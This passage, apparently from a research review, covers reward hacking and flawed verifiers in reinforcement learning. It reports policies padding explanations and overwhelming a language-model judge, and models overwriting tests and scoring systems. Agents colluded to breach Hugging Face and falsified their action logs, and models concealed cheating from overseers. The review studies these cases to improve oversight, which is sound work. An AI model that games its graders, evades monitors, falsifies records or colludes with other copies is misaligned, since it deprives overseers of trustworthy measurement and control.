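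*AutoGym* gives partial evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote office tasks, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each one eight times. In the harder of two configurations, Opus averaged below 0.30 on 39% of the tasks, compared with 21.5% of a set written by human experts. A weaker model can thus write tasks on which a stronger one often scores badly. But a low score could mean either that the task is hard or that the verifier rejects good answers, and these have opposite consequences for training. Noronha and colleagues studied the difficulty and quality of the tasks, not whether Opus would improve by training on them.

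## Experiments with deliberately flawed verifiers

In most of the studies so far, the measure used to judge the verifier was itself imperfect. The panel of frontier models that checked the rubric grader sometimes disagreed with human experts, and the Qwen Team's monitor flagged some honest work. Some researchers avoid this problem by choosing a task where a program can compute the true reward. They then deliberately weaken the verifier, train a model on it, and track both the verifier's score and the true reward.

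### A task with a computable true reward

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses access-control policies, ordered lists of rules that determine whether a software agent may take an action. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, and only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can run the policy on all of them. The model receives a request, the policy and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

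The true reward measures whether the explanation names the features that caused the decision. Suppose a policy blocks an email if the sender is an intern and the message contains a password, and allows everything else. When it blocks an email, those two features together determine the decision regardless of the other eight, and neither is enough alone. Arunkumar and colleagues call such a set a minimal sufficient reason. Precision, P, is the share of cited features that belong to such a reason, and recall, R, is the share of the reason that the explanation cites. The reward is the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), minus penalties for excess length or for stating the wrong decision.

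They weakened this exact verifier in seven ways:

- The outcome-only check looks only at whether the explanation states the right decision.
- The sufficiency reward measures how far the cited features settle the decision, with no penalty for irrelevant ones.
- The recall-only reward drops precision from the formula.
- Extraction noise misreads each feature, as cited or not cited, with a fixed probability.
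- A coarse verifier can't tell certain related features apart.
- A stale verifier uses a version of the policy with one rule missing.
- A language-model judge, Claude Haiku, replaces the program that identifies the cited features.

### Selection error

A verifier's average error says little about how it will affect training, because GRPO compares answers with each other. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measure how often a verifier ranks two explanations the wrong way round. Here are four explanations of the blocked email, assuming that half of all senders are interns and half of all messages contain a password:

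| Features cited | True reward | Sufficiency reward | Outcome-only check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role and password | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Role | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Role, password and six irrelevant features | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Two irrelevant features | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The selection error is the probability that the verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counting as half an error. Across the six pairs in the table, the sufficiency reward makes one error by scoring the padded explanation above the one that cites only the role, and half an error by scoring the padded and perfect explanations equally. Its selection error is therefore 1.5/6, or 0.25. The outcome-only check ties all six pairs, so its selection error is 0.5, the same as chance. A verifier that subtracted 0.3 from every true score would have a selection error of 0, and this constant offset would cancel out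 of GRPO's advantage.

Measuring this requires no training. Arunkumar and colleagues generated explanations from templates, so they knew which features each one cited. They also recorded whether each verifier's scores were too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

### Training on each verifier

The policy was a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that had first learned to imitate sample explanations. Its initial true reward was 0.731 on access policies held back from training. Each run lasted 150 steps, with eight explanations per group. Paired figures come from two seeds.

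| Reward used in training | Selection error | True reward at the end | Steps without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Stale | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
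| Coarse | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |

Training with the exact reward brought the true reward to a mean of 0.871. In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score on the held-out policies reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The model had learned to cite unnecessary features in its explanations. One late example cited eight features when three were enough to determine the decision, and the verifier scored it 1.00 while the exact check scored it 0.55. The explanations named more features without using more words, so a monitor that tracked length would have missed the change.

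The outcome-only check saturated almost immediately. Every explanation stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all eight explanations got the same reward and the policy learned nothing about reasons.

The stale verifier's scores were far too low, but it ranked explanations almost correctly and did little harm. The researchers had informally expected the policy to exploit the language-model judge, which gave generous scores at first. The judge's low selection error suggested that this would not happen, and in the single run that used the judge, the policy ended up doing as well as it did with the exact reward.

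To predict the damage, meaning the true reward lost compared with exact training, Arunkumar and colleagues fit a simple formula:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a signal

They estimate β at 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, and conclude that optimism is more dangerous. In these runs, that conclusion depends on counting only the steps with a signal. The 15% noise had nearly the same selection error as the sufficiency reward and reduced true reward by nearly as much, but it took all 150 updates, while the sufficiency reward took 82 and 99.

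A program computes the true reward without error, but somebody still had to choose the F1 formula. When the researchers tested six model variants on five real access policies, the one trained to pad had the highest F1 score, although the differences were within the margin of error.

### The direction replicated and the size did not

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and hardware, and with a second model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency reward lowered the true reward in all ten new comparisons, and in seven the drop was more than twice its standard error. The recall-only reward did slightly more damage. The contrast with noise was also clearer than before, because 15% noise now lowered the true reward by less than 0.02, while the sufficiency reward lowered it by 0.083 and 0.093 under the same settings.

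The size of the damage did not replicate. The original sufficiency runs lost 0.218 on average, while the new ones lost between 0.017 and 0.096. The researchers tested whether the number of trained parameters or the numerical precision explained the gap, and neither did. Researchers can therefore use the audit to detect that a verifier encourages padding, but not to predict how much a particular training run will lose.

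### Random and systematic errors

Other studies reach opposite conclusions about how much verifier errors matter. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 of these studies and attribute most of the disagreement to the type of error.

A random error depends only on whether the answer is right. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, without regard to what they say. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The difference is 0.7, or in general

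J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

When a verifier's errors are random, the learning signal weakens in proportion as J falls, but it still favours correct answers as long as J is positive. At J = 0 the reward contains no information about correctness, and below 0 it favours wrong answers.

*An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, by Andreas Plesner, Francisco Guzmán and Anish Athalye (2026), supports the view that training tolerates such errors. As Gupta and Joshi report, flipping every reward in up to 15% of the groups left the best validation score within two points of clean training. Flipping a whole group's rewards reverses all its advantages, but the other groups outweigh it. Flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered the score more, by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One possible reason is that a single flip among eight correct answers creates a large advantage where there should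 be none, while flipping all eight leaves every advantage at zero.

Tolerance also varies between models. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4.

A systematic error depends on something in the response, such as a keyword, so a policy can learn to trigger it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Kazuki Egashira and colleagues (2026) added such errors to a checker for arithmetic tasks. When the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the trigger was the opening word "Certainly". The policy did not use a trigger that worked only half the time. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage depended on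 how much the trigger raised the chance of reward and how often the policy already produced the trigger.

*Countdown-Code*, by Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues (2026), gave models a test program they could overwrite. Six models first learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Two of eight models also learned to cheat without those examples. Reinforcement learning can thus amplify a rare habit, though it did so in only a minority of these models.

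### When many problems accept the same mistake

In theory, training should not change the relative proportions of the answers a verifier accepts. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 10% of the time, and rejected answers otherwise. If training maximises reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the optimal result keeps the 3:1 ratio between the two accepted answers, because they earn the same reward. With a very small penalty, their shares rise to about 75% and 25%. The wrong answer becomes more frequent, but its share of the accepted answers is inherited from the starting model.

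In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested why real training departs from this ideal. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on the 64 products of the numbers 2 to 9. The model could give only 100 answers, from 00 to 99, so they could compute every probability exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They kept the number of errors constant and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

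Sharing matters because one set of parameters produces the answers to all problems. Suppose the verifier accepts the wrong answer 07 on a share u of the problems, and the model's overall pass rate is V. Writing 07 has an advantage of 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where it doesn't. If the model is equally likely to write 07 on every problem and all problems influence each other equally, the combined push is proportional to

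u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

With u = 0.8 and V = 0.5, the push is +0.3, and training makes 07 more likely. Once the pass rate reaches 0.9, the push is −0.1. The same flaw can therefore make 07 more likely in a weak model and less likely in a better one. Li and colleagues caution that their models violate these simplifying assumptions, so the formula doesn't predict exactly where the push changes sign.

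Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, this share fell to 2.5% after training, and true accuracy was 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the share rose to 16.0%, and true accuracy was 84.0%. In a control model with separate parameters for each problem, sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

The 16.0% is an average over ten seeds, whose results ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median below the starting share. Whether training amplified the mistake also depended on the learning rate. At the next higher rate, all ten seeds amplified the shared answer, and at the highest rates training amplified even mistakes confined to one problem. The more robust finding is that more sharing led to more wrong answers at every learning rate where training converged.

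This offers a possible explanation for the conflicting studies. A checker that accepts "python" does so on every problem, so each success encourages the same trick elsewhere. Weak unit tests usually accept a different wrong program for each task. Li and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis, and their model is far smaller than a language model. In their experiment, two repairs that removed equal numbers of verifier errors produced accuracies up to 38 points apart, so it matters whether a repair removes the mistakes that a model repeats.

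### A leaky test suite that did little measurable harm

The flaws in these experiments were artificial. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied tests that developers actually use, and registered the main analysis before collecting the data. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the same 250 short Python tasks for 400 steps, one with the original tests (about three per task) and the other with roughly a hundred extra tests per task. Zhang ran the comparison with five seeds and used the extra tests to score both copies on 292 new tasks.

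The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the model trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher on the new tasks. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, below the margin of 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance. Both models improved by only two or three points on new tasks of the same type, so a loss of 0.75 points would still be a substantial part of the gain from training. The result rules out large harm, but only for a short run in which the model learned little.

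Zhang then examined all 2,821 solutions that the original tests had rewarded but the extra tests rejected. About 48% (interval 36% to 61%) were actually wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or invalid inputs.

The share of rewarded solutions that failed the extra tests did not rise over the 400 steps. Two other small models showed no detectable rise over 800 steps, although a modest increase in one of them could easily have been missed. Untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on one trick. This pattern is expected if the errors come from the starting model, and it fits the idea that task-specific mistakes spread less.

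### What the training record cannot reveal

Zhang could find the wrong programs because a second set of tests existed. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no analysis of a training run is guaranteed to find such programs without outside information like this.

Suppose a verifier checks only the last two digits of a longer answer. Every accepted answer is correct if the developer cares only about those digits, but some are wrong if the developer wants all the digits to be right. The prompts, responses, rewards and gradients are the same in both cases, because the verifier is the same. An alarm based only on this data must therefore go off equally often in both, even though only the second case has errors to detect.

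By the same reasoning, no adjustment based on the record alone is guaranteed to fix the problem. Suppose an adjustment lowers the probability of the accepted answers that are wrong. If the right and wrong answers among those accepted were swapped, the record would be unchanged, so the same adjustment would lower the probability of the right ones.

The proof covers every definition of correctness that is consistent with the verifier, including strange ones. In practice, developers know things about correctness that the verifier doesn't check. The Qwen Team, for example, used its knowledge of what counts as cheating to list shortcuts. The stopping signal that Mahmoud and colleagues computed from the policy's own probabilities tracked their panel's scores well, but the proof shows that this can't be guaranteed for every task.

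Moya and colleagues also show when reward can rise while accuracy falls. If 60% of answers pass and 30% of those are wrong, 42% of all answers are correct. If training raises the pass rate to 90% but 60% of the passing answers are now wrong, only 36% of all answers are correct. Wrong answers can reinforce themselves because their influence on the next update grows with their share of the accepted answers.

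Their remedy uses audits, in which someone labels accepted answers as right or wrong. Each update then includes a push against the answers labelled wrong. The method first removes the part of this push that would change the overall pass rate, so probability moves from wrong accepted answers to right ones. The theoretical guarantee holds only if the audits cover every accepted wrong answer that the policy can produce and the push is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's influence.

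The test used a half-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After ordinary GRPO training, 99.4% of answers passed the verifier, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

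A quarter was probably enough because the test had one obvious shortcut, copying the hint. The model had also seen many accepted wrong answers before reinforcement learning began. Audits could miss more in a task with thousands of unrelated mistakes. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using a perfect checker in place of the flawed one on every tenth step helped when the flaw only caused a plateau. Preventing a collapse required the perfect checker on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

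### Looking for errors before training

Developers can also test a verifier before any policy trains on it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many awkward inputs. A script generates wrong answers of known types, such as a solution that mentions the right number but concludes with another, and runs them through a loose verifier and a strict one. Any answer that only the loose verifier accepts points to a likely bug.

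Ray wrote deliberately flawed checkers for maths answers, software tool calls and code, which accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong outputs respectively. Small fixes removed most of the errors. Requiring a marked final answer reduced the maths figure to 23%, and a tighter comparison of numbers reduced it to zero. For code, ignoring printed text halved the errors, and hidden tests eliminated the rest. The strict checkers made no errors on these cases, but Ray designed them with the same types of mistake in mind.

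An existing maths checker, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs. In all ten, the right value appeared in the text but not as a properly stated final answer, so a more lenient developer might count these outputs as correct. Ray did not train a language model on any of these verifiers.

Fuzzing covers only the mistakes that someone thinks to generate. Zhang instead sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false reward each task later gave, and repairing the 18 worst test suites out of 250 would have removed about half of that reward. This audit finds mistakes that the model already makes, but it could miss a shortcut that the policy discovers only during training. Developers would have to repeat the audit on later checkpoints to catch such a shortcut.

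### Whether more capable learners exploit more

The classic evidence predates RLVR. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents in four simulated environments on rewards that differed from the real goal. They varied the size of the network, the length of training, and how precisely the agent could observe and act. More capable agents often earned more of the reward they were trained on but less of the true reward. In some cases, the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold. One traffic task rewarded average speed instead of short commutes. A larger network held back the cars it controlled so that others could drive fast, which lengthened the average commute.

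Results for language models are less consistent. Arunkumar and colleagues predicted that padding would do steadily more damage as the starting model improved, but their data refuted this. They argue instead for a threshold, because a better-prepared Phi model lost 0.087 to the sufficiency reward while a weaker version lost 0.017. However, the difference between those losses could easily be chance, since their standard errors are 0.031 and 0.039.

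In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments, models of three sizes exploited a weak grader to a similar degree. Model family can matter more than size. In *Countdown-Code*, the two models that cheated after seeing a few examples were both Qwen models, while the similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all.

Longer training gives a policy more chances to find a flaw. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted eight biases in a language-model judge. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Wu and Tang (2026) let models overwrite the program that evaluated them. The models' early attempts failed and they stopped trying, but they later tried again and succeeded, most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward.

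That last condition suggests that capability has two opposing effects. A more capable model is more likely to find a shortcut, but it also solves more problems without one, so the shortcut gives it less of an advantage.

Current experiments offer little evidence about how these effects balance out in the largest models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Arunkumar and colleagues, whose exact reward would suit such a comparison, planned to train an eight-billion-parameter model, but it didn't fit in their GPU's memory.

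## Frontier models and the programs that score them

The controlled experiments used small models and deliberately weakened verifiers. The companies that build the largest models publish less about their training, but papers, incident reports and system cards (the safety reports that come with a new model) give some evidence about how large models behave when programs score them.

Most of this evidence comes from evaluation, where people use the score to judge the model, rather than from training, where the score changes the model. Cheating on an evaluation shows that the scorer has a gap and that the model tends to exploit it, but not how the model acquired that tendency.

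### Training: a policy that confused its judge

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,120 tasks on a simulated smartphone, with apps for email, messages, calendars and shopping. The Meta researchers also used the benchmark's verifier as a reward for reinforcement learning, and caught a policy exploiting it during training.

Human annotators first wrote down the actions that each task requires, counting only actions that change something, such as sending a message. The agent can read and search as much as it likes. The verifier then looks for a match for each required action:

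1. It checks that the agent used the right tools the right number of times.
2. A program compares details that must be exact, such as which email the agent replied to.
3. A language model judges details that can vary, such as the wording of a message.
4. A program checks that the actions came in a permitted order and, where it matters, at the right time.

The attempt succeeds only if every required action has a match.

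In some tasks, the user asks only for information, such as which city most of their friends live in. The final message is then the only action that counts, so the result depends almost entirely on the language-model judge. The policy learned to exploit this by putting increasingly complex code into its messages, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong answers. The researchers added the same message-style check to every task and report that this prevented further hacking.

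They also compared the verifier with human labels on 450 attempts. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful attempts that the verifier accepted.

| Verifier | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Full verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

These figures imply that about 310 of the 450 attempts had failed. The judge alone accepted about 100 of those failures, while the full verifier accepted one or two, so exact comparisons removed most of these errors. But if the labelled attempts came from ordinary agents, the precision of 0.99 doesn't show how well the verifier would perform against a policy trained against it for a long time.

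Froger and colleagues describe the exploit only briefly, with one example, so it isn't clear how much false reward the policy received before they noticed. The exploit resembles those in the experiments with flawed verifiers, because the policy could trigger the judge's error through what it wrote.

### Training: effects beyond the shortcut

Learning a shortcut on one task might change how a model behaves on others. Researchers had already found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code could behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, tested whether reward hacking on coding tasks has a similar effect.

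The study compared a reward-hacking version of the reasoning model o3-mini with a version that didn't hack. The main measure of misalignment stayed at 0%, but on a separate test, the hacking version became more likely to sabotage oversight (undermine the checks people use to supervise a model), while the other version became less likely to do so.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on records of reward hacking. It also scored 0% on the main measure, but an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" became more active. Because GPT-4o learned by imitating hacks, the o3-mini comparison is probably closer to what happens in reinforcement learning.

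These effects are much weaker than broad misalignment, but they suggest that developers who test only for broad misalignment could miss a narrower habit involving the monitoring they rely on to find reward hacking.

### Evaluation: one model, three time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measures models by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. When METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026).

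METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
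|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which can understate a model's ability because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several informative long tasks, so the interval for this estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

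METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It cautions that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

If METR had missed the cheating, it would have arrived at the figure in the last row. Unlike the simulated robots in Eureka, which couldn't alter the fitness function F, a model like Sol can interfere with the tests that measure it, so someone has to check how it passed them.

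### Evaluation: an attack aimed at the scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents were trying to achieve. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

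About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that a setup mistake had made impossible, but they still looked for a general way to get a passing score. They also expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended method.

The investigators concluded that the attack seemed mainly meant to reveal how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked their methods in this way, so they put much of their effort into defeating a safeguard that didn't exist.

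This evidence comes from an evaluation, but the behavior may have started in training. Methods like GRPO strongly reinforce a lone success, so earlier training on faulty tasks could have taught the models to look for ways around a scorer. The investigation can't confirm or rule out this explanation because it didn't cover earlier incidents during training.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. A monitor that reads such records, like the one the Qwen Team added to training, is unreliable when the records are false.

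### Evaluation: tests that reject correct work

OpenAI has audited two widely used coding benchmarks and found a different problem, which was mostly that tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 of that benchmark's 500 problems. These were the ones that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

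- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix without a function of that name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. In one case, the original developers had fixed three issues at once. The tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.
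- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, all of which o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500, and some of the 362 unaudited problems may also have flaws. This selection was also likely to miss tests that are too lenient, since o3 would tend to pass those problems. Rajan's audit used deliberately wrong patches to look for such tests.

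A test that rejects correct work makes a model look less capable than it is, but it can also favour models that have seen the answer. A model that remembers the original fix may know a function name or extra feature that the tests require but the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one problem whose tests required an unstated parameter, the model correctly recalled in its reasoning which software version had introduced it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or detailed task descriptions from memory.

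OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which covered the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, software agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 judged broken (27.4% of all 731). In the other, five human engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken overall.

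Models can pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the two reviews, only 66% to 73% of the tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed some of the broken ones. The engineers judged overly lenient tests to be the main flaw in 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. A model that passed all of these and every sound task would score only about 75% to 77%, which is still below 80.3%.

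The remaining passes must have come from tasks with overly strict tests or with incomplete or misleading instructions. A model can pass some of these by guessing, remembering or finding the missing detail. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The benchmark can therefore underrate a model on some tasks and overrate it on others.

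Neither audit measured how these flaws would affect training. But developers build many training tasks from GitHub changes in much the same way, and the audit of SWE-Gym found similar faults.

### System cards and lower rates of reward hacking

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) considers how the model will be graded or rewarded. This may be a warning sign, but a model can think about its grader without cheating. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

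*Reward Hacking*, an unofficial digest of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists several incidents in tests of dangerous capabilities. In two cases, the model changed the scoring system so that it always returned a perfect score. In two others, it used unfair methods, such as access to the correct answers, after considering whether this was ethical. In another, it submitted a less suspicious result instead of a nearly perfect one that had obviously come from cheating, and it mentioned avoiding detection in its reasoning. These counts don't establish how common the behaviour is.

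An outside test found low rates in some newer models. The AI security company Gray Swan measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives these results:

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, models from those two companies took the top seven places. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control.

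Gray Swan and METR used different tests, so the 0.8% can't be compared directly with Sol's record. If OpenAI's models are now caught cheating less often, they may have been trained better, or they may have become better at recognising tests and hiding what they do. In June, before these results, METR wrote that much lower rates of bad behaviour in future models could increase its concern because of the second possibility. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. But the incidents OpenAI had shared included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

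The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that OpenAI released Sol and the first Astra model less than two months apart. It argues that OpenAI would have had to fix serious reward hacking quickly, using new techniques that it had not successfully applied to Sol. This assumes that OpenAI trained the two models in similar ways, which the release dates can't establish.

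Gray Swan's results are good evidence that the models behave very differently in those 25 scenarios, but weaker evidence of how they behave in situations they don't recognise as tests.

### Proposals for better graders

In both audits, OpenAI recommends writing benchmark tasks specifically for evaluation instead of adapting them from existing software projects. It wants experienced software developers to write them. The earlier audit gives the example of GDPval, for which professionals write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. Private tasks are less likely to end up in training data, but human grading is expensive and would be hard to use for the very large number of attempts in reinforcement learning.

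OpenAI also proposes using models to audit graders, since models can now inspect tests, patches and records of attempts in much greater depth. The second audit suggests this works better for some flaws than for others. The engineers flagged overly lenient tests more than twice as often as the agents did, the largest difference between the two groups. A policy could exploit these tests in training, so an audit by models alone could miss many of the flaws that matter most there.

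Froger and colleagues test the verifier itself. They start with the correct actions for a task, alter them in ways that should preserve or destroy their validity, and check whether the verifier gives the right result. This covers false negatives as well as false positives, whereas Ray's fuzzing concentrated on wrong answers that a checker accepts. The method still depends on someone thinking of the alterations, and it is easy to overlook a string of code that confuses a judge.

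Developers can also revise their tests as new failures appear, much as they revise rubrics. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added a monitor that follows the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. The new evaluations can only include failures that someone has noticed.

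Another proposal is that graders should not score a model's chain of thought. If the reward depends on the chain of thought, the model can learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while it continues to cheat. METR therefore counts avoiding such training among OpenAI's good practices. OpenAI has not followed this practice perfectly, because graders could see the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models.

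### What outsiders cannot check

Anyone can inspect a public benchmark. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole public set and judges 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is consistent with OpenAI's results, since its two figures fall to roughly 23% and 25% without the tasks whose main flaw was a lenient test.

Outsiders usually can't audit the rewards used to train a commercial model in this way. Even an invited evaluator depends on the developer. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR states that this review did not change its conclusions. It also warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

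Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had more access. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They did not check OpenAI's account of the incident or its plans to prevent another one.

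Published scores can be hard to interpret for more ordinary reasons. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that each score in OpenAI's announcement was the highest at any effort level. Taking the best result from several settings can raise a score without changing the model. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran the tests.

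Outsiders have the most trouble establishing whether a flawed reward caused a particular behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether they can trace misbehaviour to specific reinforcement learning runs, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Investigators would probably need the tasks, verifiers and checkpoints from those runs, and a way to test whether changing the reward changes the behaviour.
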